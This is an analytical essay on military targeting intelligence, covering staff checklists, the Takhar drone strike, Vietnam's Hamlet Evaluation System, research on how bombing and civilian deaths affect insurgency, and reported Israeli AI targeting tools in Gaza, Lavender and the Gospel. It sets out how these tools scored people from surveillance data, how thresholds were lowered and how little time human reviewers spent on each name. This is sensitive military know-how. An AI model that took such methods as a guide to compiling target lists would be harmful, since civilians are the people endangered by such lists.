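Armed forces use checklists to make sure that staffs ask about more than the enemy's weapons and positions. PMESII stands for political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure, and American forces often add PT, for physical environment and time. ASCOPE stands for areas, structures, capabilities, organizations, people and events. PMESII divides a society into broad systems, while ASCOPE asks about things a unit can map, visit or meet. Staffs often combine them in a grid of 36 boxes, so that the box for "economic" and "structures" might contain a market. Filled in for Datta Khel, the two lists could look like this:

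| Checklist | Heading | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| PMESII | Political | Elders, government officials and Taliban all settle disputes |
| PMESII | Military | Taliban fighters, Pakistani army |
| PMESII | Economic | Chromite mines, leases, Taliban taxes |
| PMESII | Social | Clans of the Madakhel Wazir |
| PMESII | Information | Army receives notice of large meetings |
| PMESII | Infrastructure | Bus depot |
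| ASCOPE | Areas | Hill in collective ownership |
| ASCOPE | Structures | Shops around the depot |
| ASCOPE | Capabilities | Elders can negotiate a settlement |
| ASCOPE | Organizations | Khassadar force, Taliban |
| ASCOPE | People | Malik Daud Khan, Sharbat Khan |
| ASCOPE | Events | Jirga in March |

The usual objection is that this lists facts without explaining them. A staff could fill in every row of the table and still not understand why elders, policemen and Taliban would sit down together. Somebody has to connect the entries. The clans own the hill jointly, so they must agree on how to divide the rent. The elders have to meet to reach an agreement, and officials and khassadars attend because the government has stepped in to help resolve the dispute. The Taliban come because they tax the mines and claim the right to arbitrate. An analyst who understood this could expect a mixed gathering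 before it appeared on video. From the table alone, the analyst could not tell whether the men belong to one organization.

The objection is weaker in the Takhar case. An up-to-date entry under "people" would have included Amanullah, and one under "events" would have included the election campaign. Nobody needed a theory of Takhar's politics to notice that the supposed alias belonged to a well-known man. A plain inventory can expose a factual mistake like this if somebody compares it with the target file.

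### When context makes the answer worse

Local knowledge can put people in more danger as well as protect them. It can reveal, perhaps correctly, that a man whose phone data are unremarkable is the group's paymaster. It can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Suppose the analysts in Takhar had learned only that Amanullah was a former Taliban commander, still talked to the Taliban and had recently returned to the province. These facts were all true, and they would have made the strike look better justified. The analysts also needed to know that he had given up fighting in 2001 and was campaigning in public.

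Stereotypes can enter the analysis as background information about a place. The Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011) called the district a stronghold in its headline. The reputation may have been deserved, but it applied equally to the elders and the policemen. A stereotype can also distort estimates of a list's accuracy. In the invented province, 2 per cent of adults belong to an armed group and the model's list is 65 per cent right. An analyst who thinks of the province as a stronghold might assume that 20 per cent belong. The same formula would then make the list look 96 per cent right, without any new evidence about anybody on it. The analyst should be able to spot the mistake from the length of the list, because a province with that many members should produce about 188,000 flags, not 27,800.

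Expectations can also affect what people see. In February 2010, an American drone crew was following vehicles near Khod, in southern Afghanistan, and the commander on the ground already intended to attack the whole group. When the analysts watching the video reported children, the crew's sensor operator muttered, "I really doubt that children call," according to the transcript quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The analysts soon reported a man helping a child into one of the vehicles.

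Hearsay is harder to recognize, because it often comes from people who do know the area. Before an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, some intelligence suggested that the Taliban were using it. According to PBS's *U.S. troops see Afghan hospital attack*, it is unclear how much of this came from Afghan special forces, who had raided the hospital that July in search of an al-Qaeda member. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, told an adviser to a top American general that the Taliban had not overrun it, but this apparently did not reach the special forces on the ground. According to a report cited in The Intercept's *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016), a senior officer there wrote that the hospital was under Taliban control. The American military's investigation concluded that the gunship's crew had mistaken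 the hospital for another building, so the claim about the Taliban may not have caused the attack.

Published sources can repeat hearsay too. Stanford/NYU's *Living Under Drones* examined the press articles behind one well-known database of drone strikes in Pakistan. For strikes in 2012, 74 per cent of the articles cited only anonymous officials for the number of "militants" killed. An analyst who consults such a database for independent background on a district may be reading officials' earlier judgements about who was a militant, and could mistake them for new evidence.

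Even excellent local knowledge can suggest the wrong explanation. After the Takhar strike, many Afghans suspected that Qazi Kabir, a former governor of the province, had fed the Americans false information. Kabir was an old rival of Amanullah, who had been trying to keep him out of parliament, and he won a seat two weeks after the strike. Kabir denied the accusation. The special forces unit told Clark that it had received no such tip and had never heard of Kabir, although he was the most powerful man in northern Takhar. The rivalry was real, but the confusion over the SIM card is enough to explain the strike.

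## If the group has been correctly identified, what remains to be decided?

The strike in Takhar probably killed the wrong man, but a force can make its own position worse even when it finds the right people. If aircraft bomb a village that shelters guerrillas, some survivors may join them. An armed group may become more violent after a missile kills its leader. So even with a correct list of targets, a commander has to estimate the effects of each option. Researchers have studied such effects in several wars, and one of the most detailed studies concerns a computer system that the United States used in Vietnam.

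### A grade for every hamlet

In 1967 the US military in South Vietnam launched the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), a database and regular survey for tracking its campaign against the communist Viet Cong insurgents. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the system as highly controversial even then. At first, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective measure.

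The revised system began in July 1969 and had 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. Advisers and their subordinates answered them together with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. In *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors", whose observations the military converted into machine-readable "patterns of life".

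In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstruct how the computer turned the answers into a grade. It sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it first treated the five grades as equally likely, then revised their probabilities with each answer, using Bayes's rule. Suppose advisers report that insurgents collect taxes in a hamlet, and the system's tables give this answer a probability of 5 per cent in an A hamlet, 10 in a B, 20 in a C, 30 in a D and 35 in an E. These figures add up to 100, so they are also the revised probabilities of the five grades. With an A worth five points and an E worth one, the average is 2.2, which the computer would round to 2, or a D.

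The computer then combined the rounded topic scores two or three at a time until it had one grade for the hamlet. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. If only two topics mattered, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 would get a B, while a hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5 would get an A.

The probabilities in the tables were partly guesswork. They came from field officers selected to help design the Bayesian processor. The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. Even so, large changes in the grade followed real changes in security fairly well.

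Skynet used phone records, whereas the HES used a great deal of political and economic context, all of it about a hamlet's present condition. A planner could reasonably infer from a D rating that the Viet Cong were strong in a hamlet, but the system did not estimate how the residents would react to being bombed.

Planners used the grade in deciding where to bomb anyway, along with other considerations such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. Corps commanders arranged most air strikes in advance to fill a quota, and over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. Until 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning a flight, but the military shortened this procedure as the air war grew. In a given month, about 5 per cent of the hamlets that only just earned an A had air or artillery fire strike nearby,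 compared with 10 per cent of those that only just missed it. The figure was about 55 per cent for the weakest Ds and nearly 75 per cent for the strongest Es.

### What the bombing did

Planners tended to bomb hamlets where the insurgency was already strong, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. Dell and Querubin instead compared hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold, which were very similar but had different grades. Planners saw only the grades, because the computer neither printed nor saved the unrounded scores. The two economists recalculated those scores from surviving data tapes and from probability tables they found among uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington.

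In the quarter after a hamlet fell just below a threshold, the share of months with strikes nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher than for hamlets just above it. The average share was 28 per cent. There was no such gap during a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but the military did not distribute them. The grade also did not appear to affect where ground troops, naval forces or development teams went. The later differences between the hamlets therefore probably came from the bombing.

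The table gives the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average level over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
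| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The guerrilla squads were part-time fighters from the village itself, so fighters moving in from elsewhere cannot fully explain the increase. Dell and Querubin found little effect on neighbouring villages, which some American strategists had expected to take fright and turn against the insurgents. Any effect there tended to go in the same direction as in the bombed villages. They also found no clear effect on hamlet population, though others had hoped that bombing would drive peasants into the cities, where the government could control them more easily.

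Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. Even if the new grade was accurate, a planner could not tell from it whether the Viet Cong had grown stronger despite the last air strike or because of it.

The estimates have wide margins of error. For the guerrilla squads, the published standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 5 to 49 points, and the result for attacks is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Most of the outcomes also come from the same questionnaires as the grades, and advisers might have slanted their answers to justify the bombing, although separate military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction.

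A more important limit is that the estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginal grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have struck it whatever the grade, so such cases do not affect the results. The weapons were also inaccurate. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common type of aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the target. The study is therefore good evidence about bombing inhabited areas on limited intelligence, but much weaker evidence about a precise attack on a known commander.

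Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring hamlets across the boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower in one region, while the Marines in the other placed small units in villages and put more effort into aid. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the two services may have contributed, and the comparison does not show whether either approach was better than staying out of the war.

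### Whom civilians blame

Later wars have produced better data on what happens after a force kills civilians by accident. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), studied weekly records from Iraq's 104 districts between 2004 and 2009, including 168,730 insurgent attacks. They reasoned that, after accounting for the general level of violence, chance largely determines whether a stray round kills a civilian. So if insurgent attacks rise after a week with unusually many such deaths, the deaths are probably part of the cause.

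Attacks rose slightly after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell slightly after insurgents killed them. When the Coalition killed ten more civilians in a district than in the week before, attacks in the following week rose by about 0.03 per 100,000 residents. When insurgents killed ten more in their attacks, the number of attacks fell by about 0.17 per 100,000. A 2010 draft of *Who Takes the Blame?* put the duration of the effect at less than four weeks.

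Their explanation is that civilians change what they tell the Coalition to punish whichever side has harmed them. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, later found direct support for this in declassified records of tips. Tips became less frequent after government forces accidentally killed civilians. Even if a strike hits exactly the people on the list, the force may have more trouble finding the next ones, and a damage assessment made the next morning would not show this.

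In Afghanistan the effect seems to have been larger. In a talk covered by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, Shapiro estimated that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks. Dell and Querubin cite related work by the same team, in which Afghan civilian casualties were associated with more violence for up to six months. Lost tips could explain a quick rise in violence, while a slower one might come from relatives deciding to take up arms, although the timing alone does not prove that.

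Civilians do not always blame both sides equally. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) surveyed 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan, the Taliban's heartland. Because asking people directly whether they backed the Taliban would have been dangerous and probably useless, the study used endorsement experiments, which measure whether people like a policy more or less when told that a particular side supports it. Villagers harmed by the NATO-led force became more favourable to the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not produce a comparable shift towards the force. There was also suggestive evidence that small, targeted aid to people the force had harmed could undo much of the effect on their attitudes. The study randomised the endorsements but not the harm, so villages that suffered more may have differed in other ways.

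The Iraqi results also varied with the sectarian mix, though exactly how is unclear. Condra and Shapiro report in their abstract that mixed areas showed no reaction against the Coalition. In their main regressions, however, only mixed districts show a statistically clear reaction, and elsewhere in the article they describe the effects as strongest there. The estimates for Sunni districts are larger but so uncertain that they are compatible with a strong reaction, none, or a reaction in the opposite direction. A staff could not safely conclude from this study that civilian deaths in a Sunni area would have no consequences.

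The mix of loyalties in a town could affect how people respond when civilians are killed. In a divided town, people may have a real choice about which side to inform on, and each side risks losing support by killing civilians. Where most people already favour the insurgents, they may excuse a bombing by insurgents that they would never excuse from a foreign army.

### When threats and aid work

The strongest contrary evidence on indiscriminate fire comes from Chechnya. Jason Lyall's 2009 study, which both Dell and Querubin and Condra and Shapiro discuss, compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with villages it had not. Lyall argued that the choice of village was close to random because soldiers, often drunk, fired at random intervals. The shelled villages later had substantially fewer insurgent attacks. The law forbids deliberately shelling villages like this whatever the effect,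 but the result seriously challenges the claim that violence against civilians always helps insurgents.

Nobody has established why the two wars differed, but a threat can change behaviour only if people are able to comply. One American leaflet in Vietnam showed a flattened village with the warning "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Another told villagers to ask the Viet Cong to leave, but unarmed farmers had no obvious way to make them go. The same warning might have more effect where the army is present day and night and can protect people who cooperate.

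Local control also affects the kind of violence insurgents choose. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, an analysis of HES data, links killings of civilians to how much territory each side controlled. Condra and Shapiro cite the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas for the argument that selective violence works better than indiscriminate violence, at least where the side using it controls the population. People have little reason to obey if they expect punishment either way. Another study they cite found that house demolitions in Gaza could raise or lower the number of suicide attacks, depending on whether people saw the demolitions as justified.

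Aid has equally uneven results. Dell and Querubin cite a randomized study of Afghanistan's largest development programme, which improved attitudes to the government and security only in regions that were already fairly secure. Researchers found that better public services reduced violence in Iraq, but others have found that insurgents may sabotage projects that threaten their support. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (*Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, 2020) tested job training and cash payments among 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar. Training alone improved their livelihoods only modestly. A staff that chooses aid over bombing still has to work out who controls access to each project.

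### Killing the right leader

A precise attack on a leader avoids many of these problems, and a membership list seems most useful for this kind of attack. In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) compared American drone strikes in Pakistan that killed the leader they were aimed at with strikes that missed. Her main analysis covers named leaders whose group membership nobody disputes. Whether a strike hits or misses is largely luck, so the two sets of groups should be similar before the strikes. She found no significant differences between them, including in earlier trends in attacks.

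Groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader than after a failed attempt to remove one. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, and ranged from 47.7 to 70.3 per cent in those three months.

Rigterink's preferred explanation is that leaders often restrain their followers. An experienced leader knows that killing civilians can reduce support for the group, whereas a young fighter may want revenge, loot or a promotion. A new leader has less authority and good reason to avoid using the phone. Consistent with this, the increase was largest for attacks that leaders tend to dislike, such as those on civilians and those the group did not publicly claim. It was also larger in groups that depended heavily on central control. Some of her evidence also fits another explanation, since groups carried out more attacks that they did claim, perhaps to show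 that they could keep operating.

Detention can have the same effect as killing. Rigterink cites a case in which imprisoning a Hamas leader weakened the checks on who could order suicide bombings, and more bombings followed.

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions about these strikes. Johnston, in a 2012 study that also compared successful and failed attempts, found that killing leaders reduced the number or intensity of attacks. Rigterink objects that earlier studies of this type could not separate differences between groups from changes over time, and she shows that the chance that a strike in Pakistan would hit its target changed over the years. This is a good reason to prefer her estimate for Pakistan, but it does not justify applying that estimate everywhere, particularly as the groups there were unusually prone to splitting.

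Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) found that violence in Pakistan's tribal areas fell in weeks with drone strikes. They treated the exact week of a strike as close to random because it depended on things like the weather. Mir and Moore (2019) also found less violence, by comparing areas where American drones were allowed to fly with areas where they were not.

These results can be reconciled. Rigterink compares strikes that hit their target with strikes that missed, while the other two studies compare strikes or drone flights with their absence. Drones overhead may keep fighters from meeting and moving, which would reduce attacks nearby, even if killing a leader later makes his group more violent. The favourable studies also measure violence only within the tribal areas, and Johnston and Sarbahi cover only the short term, whereas Rigterink counts a group's attacks worldwide over several months.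 An officer responsible for one valley and a government worried about bombs in distant cities could therefore disagree about whether the same strike had worked.

The difficult question for the analyst is what the leader does for the group, which his score and title in a target file may not show. Killing a leader who plans attacks that nobody else could plan may weaken the group, but killing one who keeps his men from bombing markets may lead to more attacks on civilians.

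### Talks, allies and host governments

Some consequences of an attack arise far from where it takes place. In British targeting practice, a separate policy adviser considers them. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, explains that the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, while the policy adviser asks "should we?"

The commentary gives an invented example in which intelligence has correctly identified a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths, and a strike would be lawful. But his compound is near a place of great cultural importance, and he is in contact with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks and produce images that allied governments would find hard to defend. He then prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

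The example assumes everyone knows that the talks would collapse. In practice, a staff would have to estimate this and might not even know that the talks existed. It would also have to judge whether the commander could deliver a ceasefire. Rigterink mentions that the Pakistani Taliban's leader denied responsibility for suicide bombings that his organization had probably carried out after signing a peace agreement. A leader who cannot control his men may be of little use in negotiations, but killing one who can might remove the only person able to make a ceasefire hold.

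Host governments matter because they often do most of the fighting. After the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States relied largely on partner forces to defeat local branches of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and supplemented their efforts with drone strikes, according to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023). A strike that embarrasses the partner may therefore do more harm than good. Pakistan's government consented to CIA strikes for years but withdrew its consent in 2013.

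Governments sometimes take these decisions away from commanders. On the day Joe Biden became president in January 2021, his national security adviser began requiring White House permission for strikes on suspected terrorists outside war zones. According to *The enduring problem of grey drone violence*, military commanders and the CIA could reportedly decide for themselves under the previous administration. Central approval brings in people who know about alliances and negotiations, but it takes time and may leave the decision to someone who knows little about the district.

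Attacking an armed group that has a powerful sponsor can also lead to escalation. In Vietnam, the Soviet Union watched for American bombers heading towards Viet Cong headquarters and passed on warnings. The United States did not use nuclear weapons because that would have risked total war with the Soviet Union or China. Even an accurate list of Viet Cong members would not have shown what the Soviet or Chinese government intended.

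### One list, three decisions

Suppose that a force has a list of 300 members of an invented armed group, the Hill Guard, and that every name on it is correct. The best decision could still depend on facts like these:

| What the staff finds out | Strike | Amnesty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why members fight | A committed core is about to attack a town | Most joined for pay or under threat | The leader wants terms |
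| Where they are | A camp far from any village | Home villages that the government can protect | Known locations that the force can watch |
| Leader's role | Plans the attack himself | Has little hold over the conscripts | Can make his men observe a truce |
| Other governments | The host government asks for help | The host government will honour the offer | A neighbouring state is hosting talks |

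In the first case, 30 men will attack the town within two days, and the police cannot reach their camp in time. If an attack on the camp is lawful and unlikely to harm civilians, the argument for it is strong. The argument weakens if the same 30 men are sleeping in a village. Suppose a strike there would kill all of them along with six civilians, each with ten male relatives of fighting age. If one relative in ten joined the Hill Guard, it would gain six recruits and still be 24 men weaker. If half of them joined, it would be back to 300 men, and the village would probably have stopped giving tips.

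An amnesty makes more sense if 200 of the 300 joined for wages or because somebody threatened them. When the RAND Corporation interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners between 1964 and 1968, volunteers were more likely than conscripts to report economic hardship and grievances against the government. Conscripts might therefore need little more than a safe way home, while volunteers might want compensation or an official put on trial. The list would help the government check who had turned themselves in. But if the Hill Guard controls the villages and shoots deserters, hardly anyone will be able to accept even an attractive offer.

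The argument for delay depends on how likely talks are to succeed, which the list doesn't show. Suppose the group kills four people a week, a strike now would stop this at once, and talks need three more weeks. About 12 people would die during the wait. If a ceasefire would save 200 lives over the following year compared with striking now, waiting is worthwhile on these numbers when the talks have more than a 6 per cent chance of success. The staff would have to get an estimate of that chance from diplomats and people who know the group's leader, and the estimate would fall sharply if his men had already begun to ignore his orders.

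## What does Israel's use of machine-generated intelligence about Gaza show?

In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, Israeli officers reportedly worked from a list that reached 37,000 names. Software had compiled it from surveillance of most of the territory's 2.3 million people. A military staff can debate each name on a list of 300, but this is much harder with a list of 37,000. Hamas also governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, and it employed policemen and rescue workers.

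### The commander's book

Yossi Sariel, then commander of Israel's signals-intelligence Unit 8200, had set out much of the thinking in *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." He wrote that a machine can generate information from large amounts of data better than people can, but that it "can't understand context" and has no feelings or ethics. He wanted people and machines to reach decisions together.

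Sariel also proposed "targets in context", but he used "context" more narrowly there. His example was Hezbollah's rocket launchers in Lebanon. Software would help find tens of thousands of them and work out when fighters were manning each one and when an attack would not harm civilians. This information helps a commander time a strike, but not understand why a village tolerates the launcher or predict what the villagers will do afterwards.

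He imagined having 80,000 targets ready before a war and adding 1,500 new ones each day during it. He wrote that people were "the bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and that no number of staff could produce enough. This is hard to reconcile with his point about context. If analysts spend 20 minutes on each of 1,500 targets, reviewing one day's targets takes 500 hours. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them in a little over eight hours, but would have no time to add the context the machine lacks.

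Sariel illustrated his idea of teamwork with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Yohanan's study partner raised 24 objections to every idea, and both learned a great deal. After the partner died, a clever student took his place and gave 24 reasons why each idea was right, which taught the rabbi nothing. A membership score may similarly confirm what the army already believes, because the model learns from the army's own examples.

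### What the officers described

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used the two systems they described for producing targets. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings, and Lavender marks people. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The magazine does not list the features it used. Sariel's book suggests a few for a machine of this kind, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many ordinary families also change phones and move often in wartime.

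In Israel's earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the air force might kill at home even with civilians present. An officer had to cross-check evidence of the target's rank, find his address and establish when he was home. After 7 October, the sources said, the military extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior members whom it had not routinely tracked and whose identities it did not know. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred randomly chosen Lavender names by hand and judged 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the reasons for a rating or the intelligence behind it.

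After that, an officer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly listening for a male voice, because the military wings have no women. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? sent an alert when a target entered his family's home. The air force could then bomb the house if the expected civilian deaths were within the permitted number. For junior targets, it used unguided bombs to save the expensive ones. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped.

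At 20 seconds a name, ten officers could check all 37,000 names in under 21 hours each. But listening for a man's voice only catches cases where a woman is using the phone. "B.", a senior officer, said that most of Lavender's errors arose because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. All of them would pass the voice check. The fatal mistake in Takhar was also about who was using a phone.

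Fewer details about the Gospel are public. According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished, the system could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets, which let the military continue its campaign without interruption when it might otherwise have run short of them.

Software also reportedly influenced whom soldiers detained, though a detainee has at least some chance to explain who he is. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal scholar Emelie Andersin, repeats whistleblowers' claims that facial recognition at checkpoints flagged civilians as wanted militants, and that soldiers wrongly arrested and interrogated them.

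### Was the list 90 per cent right?

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but the true number of mistakes could be quite different. Chance is not the main reason, since a result of 90 per cent in a random sample of 300 names has a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points.

The accuracy of a target list depends on the threshold for adding names. B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that the number of names "changed all the time". Officers who check a sample drawn at one threshold learn little about the people they add by lowering it, because the evidence against those people is weaker. For example, if 90 per cent of the first 20,000 names were right but only 60 per cent of the next 17,000 were, the full list would contain 8,800 mistakes, or about 24 per cent.

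The test result also depended on what counted as a correct answer. According to the magazine, the reviewers confirmed "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. One officer wondered whether the term covered a man who had left Hamas, or one who helped it without drawing a salary. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the software's examples of operatives included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He objected that this would make it more likely to pick out civilians. If the reviewers used the same broad definition, they would have counted the identification of a civil defence worker as correct.

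Somebody who understood how Hamas governed had to decide which of its employees were fighters before anyone trained or tested the model, and a better algorithm could not have settled that question. Andersin makes a similar criticism of the shifting definition. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four of the digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

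### The military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for an attack. It says Habsora only suggests buildings that may merit an analyst's attention. By its account, an analyst must identify the target independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Officers must assess the expected civilian harm for each attack and may not do so by category. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

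That last denial is hard to believe. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, whom the military names only as Colonel Yoav, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* reported at the time that he credited such methods with helping to produce 200 new targets during ten days of fighting in May 2021. The tool he described may have been a program earlier than Lavender, but it plainly made predictions about people. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* later said that Lavender itself helped predict who belonged to Hamas and select targets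 for air strikes early in the war.

Much of the rest of the IDF's denial is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF mostly describes what its regulations require and the officers described what they did. Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree about how much that person looked at. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, cites Israeli academics who consider the tools a very preliminary step in targeting, which may well be true of the written procedure.

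Fortune (2024) pointed out that +972 Magazine named none of the officers, and said that it could not verify their testimony itself. But several of them were not trying to discredit the software, which makes their accounts more credible. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source defended accepting the software's errors because there was no time to investigate every junior militant.

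The officers also disagreed about timing. "E." said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two. Another officer said that the full Lavender list went into the tracking systems only a few weeks into the war, as Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Since the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender after about two weeks, E.'s version would put most of that bombing before the approval. Nobody can therefore tell from this testimony how many people died because of a Lavender score. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the military used its tools more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully check such claims without access to the systems.

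### Software and orders

Later reporting has focused on commanders' orders. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. According to a Reuters summary in Dawn, the military also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk. Ynetnews reported that the military denied the allegations.

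If the report is right, the permissive rules took effect about two weeks before officers were allowed to rely on Lavender. They were also unusual. An American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State told a defence magazine in 2021 that low-level commanders were typically permitted zero civilian deaths. He had to get special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15.

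B. said that after the first week the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Then commanders raised it again. The number of permissible strikes apparently changed a good deal without any change in the software.

The killing of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas figure, is another example. Israeli intelligence had intercepted his calls but could not find him. According to Ynetnews, it used an audio tool that analysed the sound of air strikes and sonic booms to work out where he was probably calling from. The software supplied a location, and commanders decided that the strike was worth it despite warnings that the area was densely populated.

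Even so, orders cannot explain everything, because permission to bomb the homes of junior members is of little use to an army that doesn't know who they are or where they live. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that artificial intelligence amplified existing failures in doctrine and practice and made them deadly more quickly, but did not cause the harm by itself. That explanation fits the evidence better than blaming the software or the rules alone.

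The accuracy of the list may matter less than one would expect. In an invented example, a force carries out 1,000 strikes, and one name in ten is wrong. Each strike kills its target and an average of five civilian bystanders.

| Change | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| None | 5,100 |
| Every name is correct, still 1,000 strikes | 5,000 |
| Half as many strikes | 2,550 |
| An average of one bystander per strike | 1,100 |

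Perfect identification saves 100 people if the force replaces the wrong names with correct ones and keeps up its pace. If it struck only the 900 people correctly listed, it would save another 500 bystanders. Lower limits on civilian harm or a slower campaign save thousands, though correct identification still matters a great deal to the people wrongly on the list.

In a real campaign, nobody can change the threshold, the review time or the civilian limit while holding the other two constant. According to B., commanders shouted for more targets, and officers responded by lowering the threshold. This lengthened the list, while the pace left less time to check it. A high limit on permitted civilian deaths then made each mistake deadlier, because the strike killed the wrong man's family as well. To separate these effects, an investigator would need a record of each strike showing the man's score,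 the threshold and civilian limit in force that day, the time spent on review, and who died.

Some officers also worried about what would happen after the war, which neither a score nor a civilian limit addresses. "A." recalled that nobody thought about what to do then or how people would be able to live in Gaza. B. believed that the strikes had made Israelis safer in the short term, but that Hamas would gain recruits from bereaved families ten years later. He could not know this, but the evidence from Vietnam and Iraq gives him reason to worry.

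### The failure to foresee 7 October

Unit 8200 had watched Gaza closely for years before the war, but it did not warn of the attack in which Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Critics say the unit's enthusiasm for technology like Lavender and the Gospel had damaged other ways of understanding Hamas. The failure doesn't show that either system malfunctioned, because a system that finds people who resemble known members is not designed to predict an invasion.

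The strongest version of this argument concerns how warnings reached senior officials. Unit 8200 had long let junior analysts bypass their immediate superiors and take concerns straight to the top. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, reports that the emphasis on technology eroded this "culture of warning". Ynetnews, covering the same investigation, says only that some people worry this happened. Two former senior officers told the Washington Post that the growing reliance on artificial intelligence was a key factor in Israel being unprepared.

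Language was another weakness. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb. The Jerusalem Post reports that an internal audit found the unit's software could not tell the two meanings apart. A listener with good Arabic might do so from context, such as the speaker's occupation, the season or the fact that the speaker was whispering. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that existing language models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not spoken dialects, so the military decided to build its own model.

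In *The Human-Machine Team*, Sariel predicted that within five years machines could take over more than 80 per cent of the tasks of analysts who listen to and translate enemy conversations. A unit that planned its staffing around this prediction would risk losing the people who could interpret jokes, slang and local allusions before it had software that could do so. But the unit could not have relied on analysts alone, because the volume of intercepts sometimes overwhelmed them.

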